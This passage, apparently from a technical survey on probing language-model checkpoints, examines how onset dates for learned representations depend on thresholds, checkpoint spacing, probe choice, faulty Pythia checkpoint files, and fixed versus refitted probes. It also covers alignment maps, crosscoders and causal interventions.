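$$T_\tau(F_1) \ge T_\tau(F_2) \ge \dots$$

If the measured onsets break this order, at least one probe probably fitted badly or had too little data. If they follow the order but are far apart, the onset depends mainly on how much computation the researcher allows the probe.

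*Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026) trains nonlinear probes with a range of hidden widths to predict how much of a robot's task remains. It trains them on both the true labels and shuffled ones to test whether extra width helps more on the true labels. A checkpoint study could repeat this comparison at every checkpoint and on the untrained network, tuning each probe's regularization and stopping time on separate data.

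An experiment could also plot the smallest probe that reaches the threshold at each checkpoint, an idea close to description length. In the Pythia-410M experiment of Sutter and colleagues, an eight-layer map was the reliable choice at the start of training. By the end, one layer was enough and a linear map was nearly enough. Such a curve shows the information becoming easier to extract, even though the largest map scored almost perfectly throughout.

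## Early saturation and uncertain onset dates in public checkpoint sweeps

Linear probes can also reach their maximum accuracy long before training ends. This often happens in studies of public language models, whose developers release checkpoints so that other researchers can study training without paying for it. EleutherAI released 154 checkpoints for each of its Pythia models: one at step 0, ten at doubling intervals from step 1 to step 512, and one every 1,000 steps from step 1,000 to step 143,000. For OLMo-2 1B, the Allen Institute for AI released 37 checkpoints from early training, one every 1,000 steps from step 0 to step 36,000. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) fitted fresh linear probes to all 37 OLMo-2 checkpoints.

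### Four onset dates in one training run

Each probe had to tell apart the two versions of a sentence. In the moral dataset, the versions differ by a single word, as in "She betrayed the woman" and "She greeted the woman". The sentiment pairs swap an adjective such as "excellent" for "terrible", and the syntax pairs have a grammatical error in one version. The compositional pairs keep the action the same and change a milder word that alters the action's moral meaning. For example, someone lies to her parents either to "protect" or to "humiliate" her brother.

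For each layer, Reblitz-Richardson averaged the activations over each sentence's tokens and trained a probe on the averages. The onset was the first checkpoint at which the probes' mean accuracy across the 16 layers reached 0.70.

| Dataset | Word-count baseline | Onset step | Accuracy at onset | Accuracy at step 36,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moral | 0.86 | 1,000 | 0.760 | 0.960 |
| Sentiment | 0.80 | 2,000 | 0.790 | 0.976 |
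| Compositional | 0.63 | 5,000 | 0.709 | 0.769 |
| Syntax | 0.59 | 6,000 | 0.717 | 0.774 |

The word-count baseline is the accuracy of a classifier that uses no network, only the words a sentence contains, with more weight on rare ones. The higher a dataset's baseline, the earlier the probe reaches 0.70, without exception. Reblitz-Richardson therefore does not treat the order of the onsets as evidence that the network learned the meanings of words before it learned to combine them.

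The first two onset dates are also questionable because the moral and sentiment probes were less accurate at those steps than the word counter. A threshold above the word counter's accuracy would give later dates. For the moral dataset, the onset would fall after step 1,000 and no later than step 4,000, where the average accuracy was 0.942.

### Word detection and composition

The 200 compositional pairs come in four constructions, which vary the motive for an action, its target, its consequence or the roles of the people involved. To test whether the compositional probe had only memorised words, Reblitz-Richardson trained it on three constructions and tested it on the fourth, which shares almost none of the varying words with the other three.

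On the final OLMo-2 1B model, the probe's accuracy in this transfer test was 0.848, close to the 0.858 it reached when trained on all four constructions. The word counter scored only 0.598. Over the early checkpoints, the probe's transfer accuracy rose from 0.55 at step 0 to 0.667 at step 2,000 and 0.78 at step 5,000, then levelled off near 0.82 around step 9,000.

This is good evidence that the probe did not just memorise words, but weaker evidence that the network combines words with their context. "Humiliate", "hurt" and "guilty" are all unfavourable words. If the network's vectors for them share a direction, a probe could learn that direction from three constructions and apply it to the fourth, even if the network does not combine words with their context. This shortcut would not help with some pairs, such as the one where giving bread to a "hungry" stranger is the moral version and giving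 it to a "wealthy" one is not. A probe on averaged word embeddings would be a stricter baseline than the word counter, which cannot use words that were not in its training data.

### How steady growth produces an onset and a plateau

Suppose that a probe's outputs for two equally common classes follow normal distributions with the same standard deviation. Let $d'$ be the distance between their means, measured in standard deviations. The best cutoff lies halfway between the means, so each mean is $d'/2$ away from it, and the accuracy is

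$$A = \Phi(d'/2),$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $x$. Now let $d'$ start at zero and grow by 1 every 1,000 steps. Accuracy reaches a threshold $\tau$ at step $2{,}000\,\Phi^{-1}(\tau)$.

| Threshold | $d'$ needed | Exact onset | Onset with a checkpoint every 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 1.05 | 1,050 | 2,000 |
| 0.90 | 2.56 | 2,560 | 3,000 |
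| 0.95 | 3.29 | 3,290 | 4,000 |
| 0.99 | 4.65 | 4,650 | 5,000 |

The classes move apart at the same rate throughout, so none of these dates marks an event in the network. Checkpoint spacing affects the first date most. Accuracy at step 1,000 is 69.1%, just below the threshold, so the recorded onset step is almost twice the true one.

The same steady growth produces a plateau in accuracy, which rises by 19 points in the first 1,000 steps, by 4 points in the fourth 1,000 and by less than 2 in the fifth. At step 5,000 the probe would average 0.6 errors on 96 test sentences, which is about the size of Reblitz-Richardson's moral test set. By step 10,000 it would make about three errors in ten million sentences, so no practical test set could show further growth.

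Accuracy can also rise suddenly when the underlying change is gradual. If $d'$ grew steadily by 3 every 1,000 steps, accuracy would jump from 50% to 93% between the first two checkpoints. Reblitz-Richardson describes the moral and sentiment curves as step-like and the other two as gradual, and suggests that networks acquire word-level features abruptly. But with checkpoints this far apart, the curves could also look step-like if the classes separated faster but just as smoothly.

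The choice of threshold can reverse the order in which two properties appear. Suppose that every 1,000 steps, $d'$ rises by 0.5 for property A, which starts at 1.2 in the untrained network, and by 1 for property B, which starts at zero. With a threshold of 0.70, A appears first, at step 0. Raising the threshold to 0.95 puts B first, at step 3,290, with A following at about step 4,180.

Repeating the analysis at several thresholds would expose a reversal like this. *Anticipating Errors Before Generation* (2026) does so for layers instead of training steps, comparing the layer where probes first detect a misconception with the layer where they first detect whether an answer is correct. Probes detected the misconception at an earlier layer in all six models at three of the four thresholds. At the strictest threshold, the order became less clear on one of the two datasets.

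### Measuring change after the plateau

In OLMo-2 1B, the moral probe's average accuracy was 0.942 at step 4,000 and 0.953 at step 36,000. By step 4,000, the model had been trained on about 8 billion tokens, less than 0.4% of the 2.2 trillion in its full training run.

Reblitz-Richardson looked for later change by adding random noise to the activations. The critical noise of a layer is the smallest noise level $\sigma$, from a fixed list, that brings the accuracy of an already trained probe $f$ below 0.6:

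$$\sigma^* = \min\{\sigma : A(f,\, h + \varepsilon) < 0.6\}, \qquad \varepsilon \sim \mathcal N(0, \sigma^2 I).$$

In the two-class example, with a probe direction of length 1 and a standard deviation of $s$ along it, the noise increases the spread to $\sqrt{s^2+\sigma^2}$. Accuracy then falls to 0.6 at

$$\sigma^* = s\sqrt{\left(\frac{d'}{0.507}\right)^2 - 1}.$$

The critical noise seems a useful supplement to accuracy because it keeps growing with $d'$ after accuracy has reached its ceiling, but it is also proportional to $s$. At $d' = 3.29$, accuracy is 95% and the critical noise is $6.4s$. Shrinking every activation to a quarter of its size would leave accuracy at 95% but cut the critical noise to a quarter.

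In OLMo-2, too, the critical noise averaged over layers fell, from 18.3 at step 4,000 to 4.7 at step 36,000, but most of the decline came from changes in the size of the activations rather than from the moral representation becoming more fragile. When Reblitz-Richardson rescaled each layer's activations to the same typical size at every checkpoint, retrained the probes and repeated the test, the average went from 13.8 to 15.0. The corrected measure gives little sign of change after the plateau, but it is coarse because each noise level tested is about three times the one before.

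The correction also removed most of the difference in noise tolerance between early and late layers. At step 36,000, late layers had tolerated about seven times as much noise as early ones, but their activations were also roughly eight times as large. After rescaling, the ratio of noise tolerated was about two.

Reblitz-Richardson recommends the corrected measure for comparing layers but considers the uncorrected one safe within a single layer, including across checkpoints. The results are evidence against using it across checkpoints. Uncorrected values fell in the early, middle and late layers. If each layer's activations had stayed the same size during training, rescaling them could not have made the average flat. A checkpoint sweep therefore needs the correction even if it follows only one layer. Changes in activation size could also affect a probe's margin, the distance of its examples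 from the decision boundary. They could explain why, in *Calibrated concept profiles*, the median margin rose from 13.8 to 16.5 and then fell to 14.8 while accuracy stayed at its ceiling.

Noise did reveal one difference that accuracy had missed. Reblitz-Richardson fine-tuned copies of the step-1,000 checkpoint on fables and fairy tales, on repeated statements such as "Stealing is wrong", and on text by Darwin. The best layer's accuracy was 0.74 or 0.75 in all three, but the scale-corrected critical noise was 1.37 for the repeated statements, compared with 1.75 and 1.87 for the other two. The evidence is thin, because the 95% interval for the difference between the statements and the tales runs from 0.01 to 0.91. Description length can also show changes after probe scores level off, as it did in BERT, where it kept falling.

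### Onsets before the first checkpoint or between two

If a probe's score is already above the threshold at the first checkpoint in a sweep, the sweep gives a latest possible date for the onset but no earliest one. Statisticians call such a date censored. In *Lagged Coupling* (Xun, 2026), for example, probes on six sizes of Pythia are already near their ceiling at step 1,000, where the sweep begins. The onset could lie anywhere before that, and because there is no measurement at step 0, we can't rule out that probes on the untrained networks might also have scored well.

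Pythia's early checkpoints allow onsets to be dated more precisely. *Learning to Read Out* dates the onset of 35 word categories by a stricter rule than a single crossing. Accuracy must be at least 0.55, and at least five points above its value at step 0, for three checkpoints in a row. In Pythia-160M, all the onsets fell between steps 128 and 1,000, with 19 of them at step 256. In Pythia-1B, the median was step 512. A sweep that started at step 1,000 would have dated every onset in Pythia-160M to that step. The OLMo-2 series has no checkpoint between steps 0 and 1,000, so the moral probe's recorded onset at step 1,000 could also be hundreds of steps too late.

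Wide checkpoint spacing also makes dates uncertain later in training. In *Copying Before Suppression*, Dahiya and Blondin (2026) studied sentences that mention one name twice and another once, where the correct continuation is the name mentioned once. Early in training, Pythia models tend to pick the repeated name. Pythia-160M's accuracy in choosing between the two names was lowest among the public checkpoints at step 2,000, at 31.7%, and later came close to 100%. If there was a single dip, its true bottom could lie anywhere between steps 1,000 and 3,000.

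Dahiya and Blondin trained another copy of the model and saved it every 50 steps during this period. The new copy's lowest point came at step 2,850. Checkpoint spacing may not fully explain the difference from step 2,000, because two training runs can learn at different speeds. According to the notes released with the new checkpoints, *pythia-160m-seed42-dense* (2026), the two models' losses on unseen text differed by 0.287 at step 1,000 but by no more than 0.056 from step 2,000 onward. The same step number can therefore correspond to different stages of learning in the first thousand steps or so.

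### Layers, probe seeds and training runs

Averaging scores over layers delays the measured onset of anything that only a few layers encode. If 3 of 16 layers reached 90% accuracy while the others stayed at 60%, the average would be 65.6%, still below Reblitz-Richardson's threshold. This probably affected the compositional dataset, where the information was concentrated in layers 8 to 10. Accuracy on the transfer test passed 0.70 by step 3,000, while the layer average took until step 5,000, even though the transfer test is harder than the ordinary one. This is probably because the transfer scores came from layers that encoded the information well.

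Reporting only the best layer inflates accuracy. Reblitz-Richardson also split the moral dataset into six themes, such as fairness and loyalty, and reported the highest accuracy of any layer on 16 test sentences per theme. At step 0 these scores ranged from 62.5% to 75%. If 16 layers guessed independently at random, the best of them would score about 72% on average, so the scores are no evidence that the untrained network encoded anything. One theme reached 100% at step 1,000, two at step 2,000 and three at step 3,000. This order can depend on one or two test sentences, and Reblitz-Richardson treats it as sampling noise.

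Fixing the layer in advance avoids this inflation. Ravulapalli and Chadha did this for their main Pythia sweeps, using a middle layer. In another analysis, they chose a layer separately for each checkpoint, so part of the change between checkpoints may come from switching layers. The choice of layer can greatly affect accuracy, which by the end of Pythia-1.4B's training was 0.317 higher at the best layer than at the final layer.

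Even after the layers are chosen, the onset can depend on how the sentences are split into training and test sets. Reblitz-Richardson repeated the compositional sweep with four random seeds and got onsets at steps 4,000, 4,000, 7,000 and 7,000. The published onset of 5,000 comes from the average curve. Syntax was run with only one seed, which gave an onset of 6,000, so these results cannot establish which of the two came first.

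The probe's random starting weights may also affect the measured onset. Reblitz-Richardson did not fix the seed for these weights and reports two accuracies for the moral probe at step 1,000, 0.760 and 0.731. With a threshold of 0.75, the onset would be at step 1,000 using the first accuracy and later using the second.

All these repetitions use the same network. To see how much training itself varies, *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) trained nine more copies of each of five small Pythia models, from 14 to 410 million parameters, each with different starting weights and a different data order. Linear probe scores on seven language tasks began to improve around step 1,000 and rose quickly until about step 10,000, with similar curves across seeds.

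The scores of different model sizes had an average correlation of 0.99. That number pools all tasks and checkpoints, so it would remain high even if individual onsets moved by a few checkpoints. Separate evidence suggests that some structures form at a consistent time. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) studies attention heads that continue repeated patterns, and finds narrow 95% intervals for when they appear, across three seeds for each of six combinations of batch size and context length.

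Two of the ten 410-million-parameter runs were exceptions, with sudden spikes in training loss and unusually low final accuracy. Van der Wal and colleagues also used statistics of the weights to divide every run into phases. The first transition came at step 2,000 in all ten 160-million-parameter runs. For the 410-million-parameter model, it came at step 18,000 on average, with a standard deviation of 22,600 steps, even after they excluded the two unusual runs. These transitions are changes in the weights, not probe onsets, but they show that a single run can be a poor guide to when a change usually happens.

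### Checkpoints with the wrong weights

A public checkpoint may also contain weights from a different step than the one it is labeled with. Xun computed a hash, a short fingerprint of a file's contents, for every checkpoint and found that files for different steps of the standard Pythia-2.8B contained identical weights. Xun also cites a 6 March 2026 report on EleutherAI's GitHub page that the weights were the same from step 0 to step 6,300.

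In *Learning (to reproduce Pythia 2.8b) pretraining*, William Li (2026) traced the fault through five releases of the model. In the latest one, each checkpoint of the standard model comes in several file formats with different errors. Two formats contain the same weights at every step, and these are almost identical to the final weights of a sister model, which EleutherAI meant to train on deduplicated data. A third, which splits the weights across several files, contains the sister model's weights from the matching step. Li reported that EleutherAI was fixing the files.

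The two errors would affect a probe curve differently. With the first two formats, a fresh probe would score as well at "step 0" as at the end, and a researcher might conclude that the property was already decodable from the untrained architecture. With the third, the curve would look normal but come from the wrong training run.

Ravulapalli and Chadha left Pythia-2.8B out of their sweep because of the duplicates, and Xun switched to files that had passed the check. Xun's rule is that no two checkpoints of a model may have the same hash. It catches the first error but not the second, because the sister model's checkpoints all differ from one another. Catching the second error also requires comparing hashes between models.

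The sister model's files are intact, but Li retrained its early steps on both versions of the data and got closer to the published weights with the standard version. Li calls this convincing but not conclusive evidence that EleutherAI mistakenly trained the model on the standard version. If so, comparing its onsets with those of the other deduplicated Pythias would mix the effect of model size with that of the training data.

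## Fixed probes compared with fresh probes

Even when every file contains the right weights, fresh-probe scores cannot show whether two checkpoints encode a property in the same way. A fixed probe is sensitive to such differences, but it can lead to the opposite error from a fresh one. If a researcher trains it on the final checkpoint and applies it to earlier ones, it can miss information that those checkpoints held in other directions, making the representation seem to form later than it did.

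### How rotation lowers a fixed probe's score

In the two-class example, the class means are $d'$ standard deviations apart and a fresh probe's accuracy is $\Phi(d'/2)$. Suppose that the noise has the same spread in every direction, and that the direction separating the classes at an early checkpoint lies at an angle $\theta$ to the direction at a late one. Measured along the late direction, the early classes are only $d'\cos\theta$ apart, while the noise is as large as before. The late probe's accuracy on the early checkpoint is therefore

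$$A_{s \to t} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d'\cos\theta}{2}\right).$$

For $d' = 4$ at both checkpoints, this gives:

| Angle $\theta$ | Fixed probe | Fresh probe |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 97.7% | 97.7% |
| 30° | 95.8% | 97.7% |
| 45° | 92.1% | 97.7% |
| 60° | 84.1% | 97.7% |
| 75° | 69.8% | 97.7% |
| 90° | 50.0% | 97.7% |

Small rotations barely reduce the fixed probe's accuracy, but the drop grows quickly after about 45°. Past 90°, the fixed probe does worse than guessing. Two unrelated directions in a 512-dimensional space are usually within about 5° of perpendicular, so if a property moved to an unrelated direction during training, the old probe's accuracy would be near chance.

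Now suppose that from step 1,000 onward the classes are separated by $d' = 4$, but the direction between them turns by 10° every 1,000 steps until step 10,000. Fresh probes score 98% throughout. A probe fitted at step 10,000 scores 50% at step 1,000 and first reaches 90% at step 5,000, 4,000 steps after fresh probes do. A probe fitted at step 1,000 and applied to later checkpoints falls to 50% by step 10,000, which would wrongly suggest that the network had lost the information.

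A fixed probe can also fail without rotation. If all activations shift by two standard deviations along the probe's direction, one class mean lands on the old cutoff. The probe then mislabels half of that class, and its accuracy drops from 98% to 75%. Centring the activations separately at each checkpoint removes this problem. AUROC is also unaffected, because the shift doesn't change the ranking of the examples.

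### Drift and loss in the same measurement

Ravulapalli and Chadha compared the two kinds of probe on the language model Olmo-3-7B during reinforcement learning that rewarded working code. The probes had to recover which task a prompt had paired with a name. At the start, both scored 0.864. By the last checkpoint, the fixed probe had fallen to 0.714 and the fresh one to 0.792.

Ravulapalli and Chadha warn against splitting the fixed probe's loss of 0.150 into 0.072 of lost information, which the fresh probe also shows, and 0.078 of rotation. The two-class example shows one reason. Suppose that $d'$ falls from 4 to 3 and the direction also turns by 60°. The smaller separation alone would lower accuracy by 4.4 points and the rotation alone by 13.6, but together they lower it by 20.4. The drop attributed to the rotation therefore depends on whether one counts the rotation before or after the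 loss of separation. The gap between the probes can also include shifts and changes of scale, and the fresh probe's decline may mean only that the information became harder for a linear probe to extract.

Even that decline is uncertain. Ravulapalli and Chadha detected no trend in the accuracy of refitted probes in a related analysis of 2,400 steps of code training. They have not released the raw data for their step-by-step results.

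*Train the Model, Not the Reader* has clearer examples of both drift and loss. Its fixed probes fell to near chance within 1,500 steps, but a linear correction to the activations, fitted without labels, restored them fully. The information had therefore survived in another form.

The example of loss comes from a copy of Pythia-160M trained with extra linear classifiers that kept 64 chosen words decodable. When training continued without those classifiers, fresh probes' accuracy at identifying which of the words stood eight positions back fell from 99.1% to 32.0% in 250 steps and to 16.9% in 2,000. A model that had never had the extra classifiers scored 13.6% at that point. A fixed probe would have failed in both experiments, so only the fresh probes could distinguish them.

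### Where fixed probes keep working

Some probes stay accurate for much longer. In *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances*, Liu, Lun and colleagues (2026) predicted whether a model still in training would answer test questions correctly. Their best probe was a small transformer that received the activations from every layer of OLMo-3-7B. It was fitted at step 200,000 and had an AUROC of 0.764 there and 0.751 at the last checkpoint. At step 1.4 million it scored 0.741, slightly below the 0.771 of a probe fitted at that step. The AUROC of a second design, which added small trained corrections to the network's weights, fell from 0.674 to 0.568.

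The researchers conclude that the relation between activations and correct answers is an invariant property of the architecture, which goes further than their evidence. The first probe dates from step 200,000, long after the period when representations usually change fastest. The probe may also have learned which questions are hard, and difficulty changes little between checkpoints. The results of a test with damaged weights fit this explanation. Adding noise to the weights at step 800,000 cut the model's average score from 0.498 to 0.292, but the predicted average fell only from 0.516 to 0.456. The AUROC of the probe fitted at that step fell only from 0.789 to 0.760. The probe could still rank the questions, but its predictions missed most of the drop in the model's score. A predictor that received only the question text would show how much of the ranking came from difficulty.

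Whether a probe transfers can also depend on where in the prompt it is applied. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) compared six base language models with versions their developers had further trained as assistants. The probes classified German texts as written by a person or an AI. Laubrock standardised each version's activations separately, so a simple shift or change of scale could not make a probe fail.

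On activations from the text itself, moving a probe between versions lowered $d'$ by an average of at most 0.15 at any depth. Much of this result is uninformative, because the probes were already at the highest measurable score in 89% of the comparisons on textbook summaries and 67% of those on newspaper articles. Short chat messages were a better test, with $d'$ between 1.30 and 2.48, and the largest drop for any model was 0.16.

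At the last position of the prompt, where the model produces its answer, the average loss in $d'$ across the upper third of the layers was 0.7 to 1.9. For a probe with a $d'$ of 3, losing 1.9 would lower accuracy from 93% to 71%. Probes fitted and tested on the same version still worked at this position, though in four of the six model families they did worse on at least one set of texts after the further training. The same weight changes therefore left the encoding of the text almost intact but reorganised the encoding near the answer. In Othello-GPT, the vector at each move both holds the current board and is used to predict the next move, so it is hard to say which of these results Othello-GPT would resemble.

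### Which changes to a network make a probe stale

*Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) tested fixed linear probes on two finished language models, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B, before and after common updates. The probes detected harmful requests, personal information, high-stakes situations and prompts a model should refuse. The updates included quantization, which stores a network's numbers in fewer bits, and fine-tuning with either LoRA, which trains small additions to the weight matrices, or QLoRA, which does the same on a quantized model.

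| Update | Median change in AUROC | Cases that lost at least 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Quantization, three types | −0.002 to −0.006 | 0.8% to 3.3% |
| LoRA, additions kept separate | −0.037 | 43.3% |
| LoRA, additions merged into the weights | −0.038 | 43.2% |
| QLoRA | −0.057 | 53.8% |

Probes often went stale after fine-tuning, which changes what the network computes, but worked nearly as well after quantization, which is meant to preserve the network's outputs. Successive training checkpoints are more like the fine-tuned models, so it is unsurprising when a fixed probe fails on them. Duan retrained probes in 42 cases and recovered a median of 98.1% of the lost performance, so most of the loss came from drift.

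Across all updates, 57.1% of the probes for personal information lost at least 0.05, compared with 7.9% of the probes for refusal. Two of the seven fine-tuning conditions trained the models to rewrite text containing personal information, which may explain part of the gap. If properties drift at such different rates during training, applying late probes to earlier checkpoints could put their onsets in the wrong order, because the property that drifted more would seem to have formed later.

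### Alignment maps

Instead of fitting a new probe, a researcher can translate one checkpoint's activations into the format of another. The same inputs go through both checkpoints, and the researcher fits an affine map (a matrix $A$ and an offset $b$) that predicts the activations at checkpoint $s$ from those at checkpoint $t$:

$$\min_{A,\,b} \sum_i \lVert A\,h_t(x_i) + b - h_s(x_i) \rVert^2.$$

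The old probe then runs on $A\,h_t(x) + b$. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* repaired its stale probes with this correction. About 7,000 pairs of activations were enough to restore full performance in all nine cases, including pairs of networks trained from different random seeds. Rotation alone recovered only about half of the lost performance. Recovering nearly all of it also required non-rotational changes in 16 to 64 dimensions, so the networks had stretched or mixed their directions as well as rotating them.

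Duan repaired all 111 stale cases in a similar test. The criterion was lenient, since a repair only had to recover half of the lost AUROC or bring it above 0.70, but many repairs were nearly complete. Probes for personal information returned to an AUROC between 0.853 and 0.861, compared with 0.855 before the updates.

Success with an alignment map is easy to overrate. If the old probe is linear, with weights $w$ and offset $c$, then

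$$w \cdot (A\,h_t + b) + c = (A^\top w)\cdot h_t + (w \cdot b + c),$$

which is just another linear probe on checkpoint $t$. The aligned probe therefore belongs to the same family as a fresh linear probe, and can do no better than the best member of it. The map needs no board labels, but if it is fitted to activations from a late Othello checkpoint, those activations already encode the board and so supply the labels indirectly. It could even appear to find a board in an untrained network, wherever random features let a fresh linear probe do so.

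To help rule this out, Duan fitted maps to mismatched pairs of activations and also tried random rotations. Both made the probes much worse, so the repairs depended on pairing activations from the same inputs. Duan also used separate prompts to fit the maps. This matters because a map between vectors of 4,096 numbers has 4,097 parameters for each output, so it can usually fit up to 4,097 pairs exactly, even if they are shuffled.

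The most important control for dating a representation is a map fitted from the untrained network to the late checkpoint. If that map also makes the probe work again, success at an early checkpoint is not evidence of learning. Restricting the map to rotations makes the test stricter, because a rotation preserves all distances and angles. But a rotation would fail to correct some real drift, as the nine repairs show.

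### Subspace angles

Drift can also be measured from the probes themselves. A linear probe's weights span a subspace, the set of directions that it uses. If the columns of $Q_s$ and $Q_t$ are perpendicular unit vectors spanning the subspaces of two probes, the principal angles between them are

$$\theta_i = \arccos \sigma_i(Q_s^\top Q_t),$$

where $\sigma_i$ is the $i$-th singular value. An angle of 0° means a shared direction, and 90° means that a direction in one subspace is perpendicular to the other subspace.

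Müller-Eberstein and colleagues calculated these angles for their probes on BERT. Between steps 1,000 and 10,000, when scores rose fastest, the subspaces turned by about 45° from one checkpoint to the next. Late in training they still turned by 5° to 20°, even for tasks whose scores had levelled off. Probes on networks with different random seeds were more than 80° apart at the same step.

Several moderate turns can add up to a large one. If a direction turned by 45° five times, each time towards a new dimension, its cosine with the original direction would be $0.707^5 = 0.18$, an angle of 80°. With $d' = 4$, a fixed probe's accuracy would fall from 98% to 64%. A probe trained at step 10,000 could therefore fail at step 1,000 even if the property was easy to decode at both steps.

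Angles can exaggerate drift. If two activation components always have the same value, one probe may read the first and another the second, so their weights are perpendicular even though their predictions are identical. Fitting two probes to different halves of the data at one checkpoint would show how large an angle arises from the fitting alone. Angles can also miss drift. If a network swapped the directions for "mine" and "yours", the subspace would be unchanged and the angle would be 0°, but a fixed probe would get the owner of every disc wrong. Angles of 45° over one interval and 10° over another also can't be compared directly as speeds if the intervals differ in length.

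### Crosscoders

Fixed probes, alignment maps and subspace angles all start from a property that the researcher has chosen. A crosscoder instead learns a list of features from several checkpoints at once, without labels. For the activations $h_c$ of checkpoint $c$ it computes

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_c E_c h_c + b\Big), \qquad \hat h_c = D_c f + b_c.$$

The feature values $f$ are the same for all checkpoints, but each checkpoint has its own encoder $E_c$ and decoder $D_c$. Training reduces the reconstruction error plus a penalty that keeps most features at zero for any given input:

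$$\sum_c \lVert h_c - \hat h_c \rVert^2 + \sum_c \sum_i f_i \lVert D_{c,i} \rVert.$$

The vector $D_{c,i}$ gives the direction of feature $i$ at checkpoint $c$. This direction can change between checkpoints without making the feature look new. For two checkpoints, the relative decoder norm $\lVert D_{2,i}\rVert / (\lVert D_{1,i}\rVert + \lVert D_{2,i}\rVert)$ is near 0 if the feature belongs mainly to the first, near 1 if it belongs mainly to the second, and near 0.5 if they share it.

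*Crosscoding Through Time* (Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut, 2025) applied this to Pythia, OLMo and BLOOM models with about a billion parameters. Pythia's accuracy on matching verbs to their subjects rose from near chance to above 90% between 128 million and 4 billion training tokens, then stayed level. Bayazit and colleagues ranked features by their estimated effect on this task. Several features that mattered early responded to word fragments such as "-ans". A feature for plural nouns describing people had appeared by 4 billion tokens, and one for nouns formed from verbs was strongest at 286 billion. So new features were appearing after accuracy had levelled off, which a saturated probe curve would not show.

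The relative decoder norm does not cleanly measure when a feature first appears. If an early checkpoint encodes a feature exactly as a late one does but with activations a quarter of the size, the ratio is 0.8, and the feature looks specific to the late checkpoint unless the researcher rescales the activations first. The encoder also combines activations from all the checkpoints, so a shared feature may be accurately computable only from the late ones. Bayazit and colleagues add that early features are often hard to interpret and that labelling them is partly subjective. To find a board representation this way, a researcher would still have to compare the features with the true state of each square.

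### Reading the two scores together

The most informative design fits a probe at every checkpoint and tests each probe at all checkpoints. The scores form a grid, with fresh probes on the diagonal and fixed probes everywhere else. A block of high scores marks a period when the encoding changed little. With only one fixed probe, usually from the end of training, each earlier checkpoint has one of four results, depending on whether the fresh and fixed probes each score high or low. A high score is one clearly above the untrained baseline and simple baselines such as occupancy.

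| Fresh probe | Fixed probe | Most likely reading | Useful check |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | The property is decodable, in largely the final format | A baseline from shuffled training data |
| High | Low | The property is decodable, in a different format | Centring and an alignment map, with controls |
| Low | Low | This kind of probe cannot decode the property | A stronger probe or more data |
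| Low | High | The fresh probe fitted badly | More data or different regularization |

High scores from both the fixed and the fresh probe are the best evidence of continuity, but the fixed probe may be using a simpler feature that both checkpoints encode. A late Othello probe could score well on an early checkpoint by recognising empty squares, so a researcher should score it only on occupied squares, where it has to identify the disc's owner.

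The onset of a representation is hardest to date when the fresh probe scores high and the fixed probe scores low. The network may have represented the board in an earlier format, or the fresh probe may have assembled the board from features that the network had not yet combined. An alignment map cannot distinguish these cases if it is flexible enough to combine the features itself. The fresh onset is then an early estimate and the fixed onset a late one, and reporting the interval between them is more honest than reporting either date alone. The true date may still fall outside that interval, because a poorly fitted fresh probe can also give a late date.

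When both scores are low, the conclusion applies only to the probe family, as the linear black-and-white probes on Othello-GPT showed.

If a fixed probe clearly outperforms a fresh probe of the same kind, the fresh probe was probably fitted poorly. It may have had too few training examples, or regularization that was too strong for the small activations at early checkpoints. In that case, the fixed probe's score is the better lower bound on what a probe of that kind can decode.

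## Interventions at each checkpoint

Neither fresh nor fixed probes can show whether the network uses the information they decode. Testing that requires an intervention. Li and colleagues intervened on the finished Othello-GPT by changing its activations until their probe's output matched a board with one square altered. They then checked whether the network's predicted moves were legal on the altered board.

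*Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) found that board edits in Othello-GPT worked mostly in the middle layers and early in the game. A checkpoint sweep that edits only the last layer or only late positions could miss a board representation that the network uses elsewhere.

### Three edits and their controls

Let $h$ be the activation vector at one layer and token, and let $\hat w$ be a linear probe's weight vector, rescaled to length 1. The simplest edit, which researchers call steering, adds a multiple of that direction:

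$$h' = h + \lambda\hat w.$$

The control adds random directions of the same length at the same place. For a small edit, the score of an answer changes roughly in proportion:

$$\Delta s \approx \lambda\, g\cdot\hat w = \lambda\lVert g\rVert\cos\theta,$$

where $g$ is the gradient of the score (the direction in which it rises fastest) and $\theta$ is the angle between $g$ and $\hat w$. For random directions in $d$ dimensions, $\cos\theta$ has a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt d$, or 0.022 for the 2,048 numbers in Pythia-1.4B's residual stream. A probe direction at 80° to the gradient has a cosine of 0.17, almost eight standard deviations from the random average. Steering can therefore beat the random control easily and still have a small effect.

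Swapping activations takes two inputs. The researcher runs the network on a source input and records an activation, then runs it on a base input and pastes the recorded activation in at the matching place. If the output moves towards the answer for the source, the activation carried something that the later layers use. Arora, Jurafsky and Potts (2024), in *CausalGym*, swap only the component along one direction $a$ of length 1:

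$$h_b' = h_b + \big((h_s - h_b)\cdot a\big)\,a.$$

The control for this edit is to swap along a random direction. For a whole-vector swap, researchers can instead replace the vector with random numbers scaled to its original length, which removes the old activation without copying anything from the source.

Dahiya and Blondin used this second control on Pythia-160M, in sentences where the model should continue with the name mentioned once. At step 2,000, they replaced the activation at the repeated name's second mention with one from another sentence, which moved the model's preference towards the correct name by 0.953 logits, the units of the model's raw output scores. Replacing it with a random vector moved the preference by 0.920. At the end of training, the same two edits moved the preference away from the correct name by 4.123 and 4.126 logits. The effect therefore came from removing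 the original activation, regardless of what replaced it. That activation also went from harming the model's answers early in training to helping them later.

Removing a direction means subtracting the activation's component along it:

$$h' = h - (h\cdot\hat w)\,\hat w.$$

If removing the part of the activations that lies along the probe directions lowers performance, the network seems to have needed that part. The control removes the same number of random directions. Removing a direction along which activations vary widely can lower performance more for that reason alone, so *Refit the Probe* also compares each probe direction with random directions of similar variance.

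### Xun's null results on Pythia

Xun applied the first of these edits to six sizes of Pythia, from 160 million to 12 billion parameters, at eight checkpoints from step 1,000 to step 143,000. The tasks came from four families of short-answer prompts, some of which added distracting cues or had answers that conflicted with what the model would otherwise predict. Xun measured how much adding a unit vector along the probe's direction raised the correct answer's logit relative to that of the strongest competing answer.

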